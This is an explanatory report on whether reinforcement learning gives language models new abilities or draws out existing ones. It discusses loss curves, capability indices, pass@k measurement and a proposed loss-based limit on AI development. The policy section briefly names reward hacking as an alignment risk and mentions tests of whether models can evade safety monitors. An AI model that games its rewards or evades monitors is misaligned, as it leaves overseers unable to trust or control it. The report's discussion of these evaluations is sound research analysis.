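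### Two loss curves

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote the GPT-4.5 team calling this codebase its best test, because the team knew the code was not on the internet. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column here converts each loss into the probability that a model typically gives the correct token (e^−loss, a geometric mean).

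| Model or threshold | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki thinks the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. On this view, RL uses what pre-training has built. The table fits this view, since new abilities appeared as the loss fell. But OpenAI was also increasing RL over the same years, so the table can't show which stage the mathematical results depended on. Nobody used the loss to predict those results, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, complains that nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss.

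Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), it runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. Each company tests on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not the loss values.

### Different scores at nearly the same loss

Kaplan compared finished models using a capability index, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According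 to the notes *Epoch AI*, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

The AECI scores and OpenAI losses in the next table come from Kaplan's article, as reported in Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores, with uncertainty ranges. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI | Public ECI |
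|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the AECI score rose by 22 points, more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both o1 and o3. The models rank in the same order on the public index, where the ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't explain the result. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the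 least it will be able to do, but not the most.

Similarly, Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which was larger, is the exception. On the public index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0.

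Pre-training still improved scores when it lowered the loss. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and has a loss 0.028 lower, and neither is a reasoning model. If the lower loss produced all 10 points, then at the same rate o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o matches the gain from lowering the loss by about 0.06. This estimate is based on only one pair of models, and the equivalent reduction in loss would be larger if better post-training produced some of GPT-4.5's gain.

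These figures don't show whether post-training created the new abilities or elicited ones the base model already had, because a benchmark index would rise in either case. In the chess experiments, RL raised the score for a single attempt a lot but the score for 16 attempts very little. An index based on single attempts would have shown only the large gain. To tell whether an ability is new, researchers would need to know what the base model could do in many attempts, which neither the loss nor the index measures.

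### What else changed between the models

These models differed in inference compute as well as in RL. The public scores for o1 and o3 come from their high reasoning settings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking for its score. Ord estimated that most of Sonnet 3.7's improvement over 3.6 came from using about 30 times as many tokens productively. RL taught the models to use that extra compute, so the table measures the combined effect of the two, and their contributions can't simply be added up.

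Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and other kinds of RL. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 3 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at almost the same loss, before Anthropic had released a model with extended reasoning. The figures don't show which change in post-training caused the gain.

Pre-training can also improve without lowering the loss. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If a newer base model reached the same loss with fewer parameters, the current chart would show no progress, but each rollout would take less compute, so the same compute budget would allow more RL. Some of the gain that appears to come from post-training could therefore depend on base models that take less compute to run.

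Loss per token depends partly on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole code equally well would have a loss per token about 5% higher, or 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It matters less for comparing GPT-4o with o1 and o3, because all three came after the change.

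Ord also suggests that the shape of OpenAI's curve may result from how the company measured it. He says that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

### Progress at a fixed loss in open models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a check on several of these problems. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The measure did not depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov then fitted a formula of this form:

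ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Models gained an estimated 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss (the constant c), with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models of the period gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as the overall trend, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code or on other text, which is evidence against Ord's concern about code, at least for open models.

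The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time apart from the loss, including RL, longer reasoning, better fine-tuning, and perhaps pre-training data that helped with the benchmarks without lowering the loss. The 52% therefore estimates the combined contribution of these changes, not RL's alone. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 suggest a much larger share, because its loss barely changed, but its share since early 2026 may well be smaller.

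### When progress sped up

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold acceleration. o3's gain over GPT-4o is roughly equivalent to a 0.06 reduction in loss. Pre-training would have taken almost three years to achieve that reduction at the earlier rate, but OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in 11 months. At the rate since February 2026, the same reduction takes about five months.

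The earlier rate is an average over an uneven period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart, and then stayed almost flat for nearly three years. The recent rate is about twice the rate during OpenAI's last period of rapid improvement, and the factor of seven is so large in part because the earlier average includes the flat years.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. A model known as Spud followed in about March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used compute that it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would also have left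 time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw offers this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, part of the recent fall comes from OpenAI making up for lost progress, and that part could slow once OpenAI has used its backlog of research. However, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks another burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

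Capability scores had begun rising faster much earlier, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A separate measure by the evaluation group METR, the length of task AI systems can complete, began rising 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that this timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. But OpenAI didn't release its first o1 model until September 2024, five months after the ECI score sped up. April may just be where the two lines fitted to the scores meet, or other improvements may have started the acceleration.

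The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread. In this account, progress accelerated only at OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI then led the field for long enough that its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have had the same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. Many people instead attribute the second acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research, but if RL caused the first and coding agents the second, one might expect some company to have accelerated twice, and each did so only once.

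The public scores support the first part of this. OpenAI's best score rose by about 2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then by about 17 points a year up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's best score rose by 11 to 15 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with no obvious break in 2024. OpenAI's rate more than doubled, though the ratio depends heavily on which models mark the ends of each period.

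The second part is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. By February 2025, well before Anthropic's break, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 10 points over 3.5 at nearly the same loss. Anthropic may have done much more RL later in the year, but that can't be seen in the index. The data for each company are also sparse and noisy. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's scores did not start rising faster a second time, although its loss began to fall much faster in 2026. Either the effect was too recent to show, or faster gains from pre-training were making up for slower gains from RL.

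### RL's share of training compute

During this period, RL grew from a small share of training compute to a large one. Estimates put RL compute at about 1% of pre-training compute for o1, 10% for o3, 3.75% to 20% for DeepSeek's reasoning models, and roughly 100% for Grok 4 in July 2025. These figures show the general trend, but they come from outsiders' estimates and an xAI chart without numbers, and the three companies used different training recipes.

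In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute could catch up with total training compute within about a year, and that growth in RL compute would then slow. If xAI drew its chart to scale, it had nearly reached the first point two months later. No comparable figures exist for testing whether growth would then slow.

Newer disclosures give totals or general descriptions without the split between the stages. According to Faisal, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Lambert (2026) observes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too expensive for most researchers, much as pre-training was by early 2023. That is consistent with large RL budgets but doesn't show that RL's share of compute is still rising. OpenAI has scaled up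 pre-training again, and if other companies do the same, RL compute could keep growing while its share of the total falls.

### The dispute over limiting loss

OpenAI had a policy reason for publishing its curve. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

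Kaplan supports sharing loss data but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure what RL adds, as the comparison at equal loss illustrates. Faisal notes that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

A developer can also change the loss without changing the model much. oaoage lists the training set-up and the test format among the things that affect it. Suppose a developer adjusted a model to give every correct token 10% less probability than before. Its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In most cases, the model would still rank the same token first. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.

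The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, since they could still raise capability through RL without lowering the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica attributes the concern to RL's own alignment problems, of which reward hacking is one. Lorica adds that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which would let them move faster once the limit was lifted.

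These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal included other measurements. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside each laboratory would check the results. Kaplan also calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage.

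If open models are a guide, a limit on loss would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov calculates that it could at most halve the rate, because models gained about half as much each year at a fixed loss as they did overall. That estimate comes from a period without a limit. Under one, developers would move researchers and compute from pre-training to RL, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. But in the chess experiments, the same RL compute added about three times as many points to the best base models as to the worst. If large language models behave the same way, holding the loss fixed would also reduce what developers could gain from more RL. Ivanov's formula does not include this effect, because it adds 6.9 points a year whatever the loss.

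## What counts as a new capability

Whether RL gives a model a new ability or only draws out an old one depends partly on what counts as new, and researchers use at least four criteria. An ability counts as new if:

- the base model gave every correct answer a probability of zero (the zero-probability criterion)
- the base model did not find a correct answer within a stated number of attempts, such as 256 (the sampling criterion)
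- the trained model can carry a method over to unfamiliar problems (the transfer criterion)
- the trained model does reliably what the base model did only rarely (the reliability criterion).

People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether an ability is new. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a small RL-trained model on hard graph-coloring puzzles. It solved 96% in one attempt, while the model it started from solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. The ability is therefore new under the reliability criterion but not under the sampling criterion.

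### Hard cases

Under the zero-probability criterion, almost no capability counts as new. A language model uses a function called softmax to turn its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, and Wu and colleagues note that this gives every finite text a probability above zero. This is true even of a model with random parameters, so by this criterion pre-training creates no new capabilities either. If such a model had a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens, it would write any particular 100-token proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

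Some sampling settings give certain outputs a probability of exactly zero. Top-p sampling at 0.95, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and drops the rest. But if zero probability meant that a model lacked an ability, changing the setting could create or remove the ability without any change to the model.

The sampling criterion easily excludes the random model, since no feasible number of attempts would produce the proof. It is harder to apply when the base model finds a solution once in a million attempts. The model can already produce the solution in some sense, but 1,000 attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Even after a million attempts, someone would still have to recognise it among the wrong answers. A proof checker could do this, so the search would only require a lot of compute, but without a checker the solution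 is useless.

A much milder case shows how much the checker matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a model wrote 100 programs for each of 164 programming problems. At least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. The program whose tokens had the highest average log probability passed for only 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% for a single attempt.

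Of the four criteria, only transfer excludes memorised answers. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how unfamiliar a problem must be. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, one of them based on Rubik's Cube, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models had not seen the chains before, but they had practised every kind of step in them.

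The reliability criterion can be too broad. For example, part of the gain that Bansal and colleagues measured may have come from learning the answer format, which few people would call a new mathematical ability.

| Effect of training | Zero probability | Sampling (1,000 attempts) | Transfer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rises from one in a million to 50% | Not new | New | Needs a separate test | New |
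| Success rises from 2% to 90% | Not new | Not new | Needs a separate test | New |
| The model memorises answers it had almost never found | Not new | New | Not new | New |
| The model learns the answer format | Not new | Usually not new | Not new | New |

### Pass@k and its estimator

Most studies of this question apply the sampling criterion using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score on a test is the average pass@k over its problems.

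Researchers don't know p, and making exactly k attempts gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues therefore made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of selections with no correct answer, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share with at least one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and in 56 of them all three are wrong, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

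The formula above is unbiased, whereas the simpler estimate that replaces p with c/n is too low on average. For example, if a problem has p = 0.5, its true pass@2 is 75%. With two attempts, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The simpler estimate is 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, for an average of 62.5%. The formula above gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for an average of 75%.

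Pass@k also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help when only one has to be right. Testing two models at the same temperature can therefore favor one of them.

### When two curves cross

Suppose model A solves every problem with probability 0.02. Model B solves 80% of problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

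| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 80.0% |
| 32 | 47.6% | 80.0% |
| 80 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 80.0% |

The curves cross just before k = 80. Much of the current dispute began when Yue, Chen and colleagues reported such crossings in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), with base models behaving like A and their RL-trained versions like B.

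Which model is more capable depends on the use. B is better for someone who asks a question once and has to trust the answer. Sampling many answers from A and taking the most common one doesn't fix this, because the correct answer appears only 2% of the time and is chosen only if every wrong answer is rarer. B is also far better for work with many steps. If a task requires solving five such problems in a row, each on the first try, B succeeds 19% of the time and A about three times in a billion.

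If a reliable checker is available and attempts take little compute, A can solve more problems than B, at an average of 50 attempts each. Using both takes fewer attempts than using A alone. Out of 100 problems, B would quickly solve about 80, and A would need about 1,000 attempts for the other 20, compared with 5,000 for all 100.

A may also be the better starting point for more RL. In a group of 8 rollouts, it has a 15% chance of solving any given problem at least once, so RLVR can eventually learn from every problem. B would get no direct signal from the fifth of the problems it never solves.

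Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure that separates the two kinds of strength. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. For A it is 100% up to τ = 0.02 and zero above that. For B it is 80% up to τ = 0.9. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

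At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is 0.02 for A and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for B. At k = 256, thresholds below 0.02 have 99.4% of the weight. Pass@256 therefore depends mainly on whether a model ever succeeds, and only slightly on how often.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Guessing at random among 30 possible answers has a 3.3% chance of being right on one attempt and a 98.7% chance of being right at least once in 128. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 distinct values, and the model they started from solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. On a version that differed from the training problems, it beat the RL-trained models when each model had many attempts per problem. But the share of problems it solved fell sharply when they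 counted a problem as solved only if at least 2.5% of attempts were correct.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer to a problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but requiring a three-digit answer does little to rule out lucky guesses over that many attempts.

Yue and colleagues reply that they found the same pattern on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. This is good evidence that rare successes often come from sound reasoning rather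 than lucky guesses, although the AIME sample is tiny.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the test itself stricter. Their CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning) uses the same estimator but replaces c with d, the number of attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

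CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the *DAPO* recipe. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up and sometimes moved ahead. Under CoT-pass@k, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, whose problems the base model could already solve in a few attempts. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, whereas the training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

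Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's rollouts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half reach it 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so GRPO gives rollouts with sound reasoning an average advantage of +0.70 and those with flawed reasoning −0.70. A flawed rollout that reaches the right answer still gets the same advantage as a sound one that does. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

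The weak point of CoT-pass@k is the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. But a larger k makes it more likely that a judge's mistake will affect the result, just as it does for lucky guesses. If 1% of attempts reach the right answer by bad reasoning and the judge accepts 5% of those, a model that produces no sound solutions still has a 40% chance of passing within 1,024 attempts. The measure also requires complete reasoning, so it penalises a model that skips steps it could have filled in. The AIME results are therefore evidence that RL made sound, fully written reasoning more common, but they don't settle whether the base model lacked it.

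### The sampling budget

Any result under the sampling criterion depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is about 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024.

Wang and colleagues treat a problem as outside a model's ability if the model fails it 128 times, and as within its ability if the success rate is at least 12.5%. In their example, a task has five steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time, so it completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%, and the model has gained an ability by their definition. In their experiment, 22.6% of the problems that a model had failed 128 times reached the 12.5% threshold after RL, with an average success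 rate of about 60%.

Under the sampling criterion, whether an improvement counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. At the illustration's success rate of 0.24% per attempt, the base model would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. The improvement is real in either case, and large enough to matter to a user.

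*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds the sampling budget into its training method. It sorts problems by the attempt on which a model first succeeds, from "Easy" (the first attempt) to "Beyond" (none of 256). Because these labels vary between runs, the method averages over three. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average would look unsolvable in 37% of single runs. The model is also shown a few solutions written by a stronger model before RL, so RL may not be the only reason if it later solves a "Beyond" problem.

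Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would contain the solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is feasible in practice. This is a fair defense of the test, but it limits the conclusion to a given number of attempts. Anyone claiming that RL did or did not add a capability should therefore state that number and preferably show the whole curve of success rate against attempts.

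### Problems gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same or fall even when it solves new problems after RL. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, a model solved 12 language problems before RL and 12 after, but only 10 were the same. Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, code and other subjects, another model solved 48 new ones after RL but no longer solved 175 others, a net loss of 127.

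Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in average pass@256 doesn't show that RL taught a model nothing new. They used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on 976 other problems. They accepted a response if any boxed answer in it was right, so that formatting wouldn't count as ability. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before RL, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 it had previously solved at least once.

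Chance could produce some of these changes. If a model's success rate on a problem stays the same, and two rounds of 256 attempts contain c successes in total, the probability that all of them fall in the second round is C(256, c)/C(512, c). That is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 38 gains, 21 had only one success and 3 had at least five. Of the 152 losses, 32 had at least five successes before RL, so the evidence for losses is much stronger than for gains.

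Chen and colleagues add that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints during training, which a single lucky attempt can't explain. But the base model could have failed some of them in the first test through bad luck. A model with a steady success rate of 0.4% fails 256 times in a row 36% of the time, and it then succeeds at least once in each of two later rounds of 256 attempts 41% of the time. Running the base model several thousand more times on those 68 problems would show how many it could already solve.

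## The case that reinforcement learning only elicits

The argument that RL gives a model no new abilities has two premises and a conclusion:

1. RL reinforces only answers that the model samples during training.
2. The answers it samples come from the base model.
3. RL therefore changes how probable the base model's answers are, without adding new ones.

RL reinforces only sampled answers, because only those receive rewards, and few critics dispute this. They object to the claim that the samples come from the base model, which is strictly true only of the first update. Every later update uses samples from a model that training has already changed, and a change learned on one problem can make a new answer likely on another. After thousands of updates, the model could be sampling answers that the base model would almost never have written. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens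 in practice.

An early study, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), concluded that RL explored little beyond the solutions that models already produced after supervised fine-tuning. Yet RL raised both the accuracy of single answers and pass@96, so the models solved more problems even though they stayed close to known solutions.

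### Where the base models overtake

Yue and colleagues made the argument prominent in 2025. They compared RL-trained models with the models they started from, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained with GRPO. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems with images, all three of which had some fine-tuning before RL. They used the same prompts and sampling temperature for both models in each pair.

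The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

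Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, applying six RL algorithms to Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested on 821 others:

| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
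| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, 150 updates | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 updates | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 updates | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These results are more mixed than the headline finding. With three of the six algorithms, the trained model matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. On the easier MATH500, it did so with all six. The clearest losses came with longer training. Between 150 and 450 updates of GRPO, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%. On the test problems, the score for one attempt rose by only 3 points, and the score for 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points. Some researchers therefore blame the losses on overtraining rather than on RL itself.

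The table is still good evidence that RL mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. All six algorithms more than doubled the score for one attempt, but none raised the score for 256 attempts by even a point. Reduced variety explains only part of the shortfall at many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model.

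They also checked whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's answers. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on 16 answers from each model. The RL-trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's answers, so token by token they were typical of what the base model writes.

Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a few that the base model would rarely choose. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains 5 tokens that the base model gives a probability of 0.001 each. Each adds 6.9 to the total loss, which raises the average by 5 × 6.9 / 1,000, or 0.035, in all. That would raise a perplexity of 1.20 to only 1.24, but the base model would choose all five tokens with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

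### What distillation adds

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model, the teacher. The argument about RL doesn't apply to distillation, because the training examples come from the teacher rather than the model itself. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It solved clearly more problems than the base model whether the models had few or many attempts at each problem, so the test can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

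Wu and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) recipe. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning matched or beat the base model on all six benchmarks, while RL fell below it on four. On Minerva, RL led 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and RL 55.1%.

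These results show that a student model can learn from solutions it would rarely find on its own, but not where the teacher's abilities came from. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, learned much of its reasoning through RL on a base model far larger than the student, so it is still unclear whether RL created those abilities or elicited them from the base model.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues also give the argument a mathematical form. They consider an idealised kind of RL that reaches a target success rate while changing the base model's probabilities as little as possible. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. If the base model is correct with probability c, and each correct answer gets w times the weight of a wrong one, the new success rate is

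wc / (1 − c + wc)

Suppose c is 0.1% and w is 999. The success rate rises to 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.999), or 50%, and every correct answer becomes 500 times as likely. A method that appeared in 1% of the correct answers still appears in 1% of them, and an answer that had zero probability still has zero probability.

The formula gives a precise sense in which RL only reweights, but it sets a very weak limit. Softmax gives every text some probability, so the formula allows RL to make almost any rare solution common. It also implies that pass@k can never fall, because no problem's success rate goes down. Any drop in pass@k must therefore come from differences between actual training and the formula's ideal.

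The losses are common. Wu and colleagues counted how many problems each model solved at least once, first before RL and then after it. They mostly allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, but only 256 for OLMo-2, which they tested only on mathematics.

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
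| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

If RL had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. For Phi-4 and OLMo-2, the gains and losses are close enough to equal that chance could explain the difference, but for ProRL they are not. None of the starting models was a true base model. ProRL, AceReason and Skywork started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so their rows measure what RL added to a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one.

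Results also differed widely between the tasks included in the totals. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. On coloring graphs with 20 vertices, the starting model solved none of the problems in one attempt but 90% in 4,096 attempts. ProRL solved 88% in one attempt and all of them within eight.

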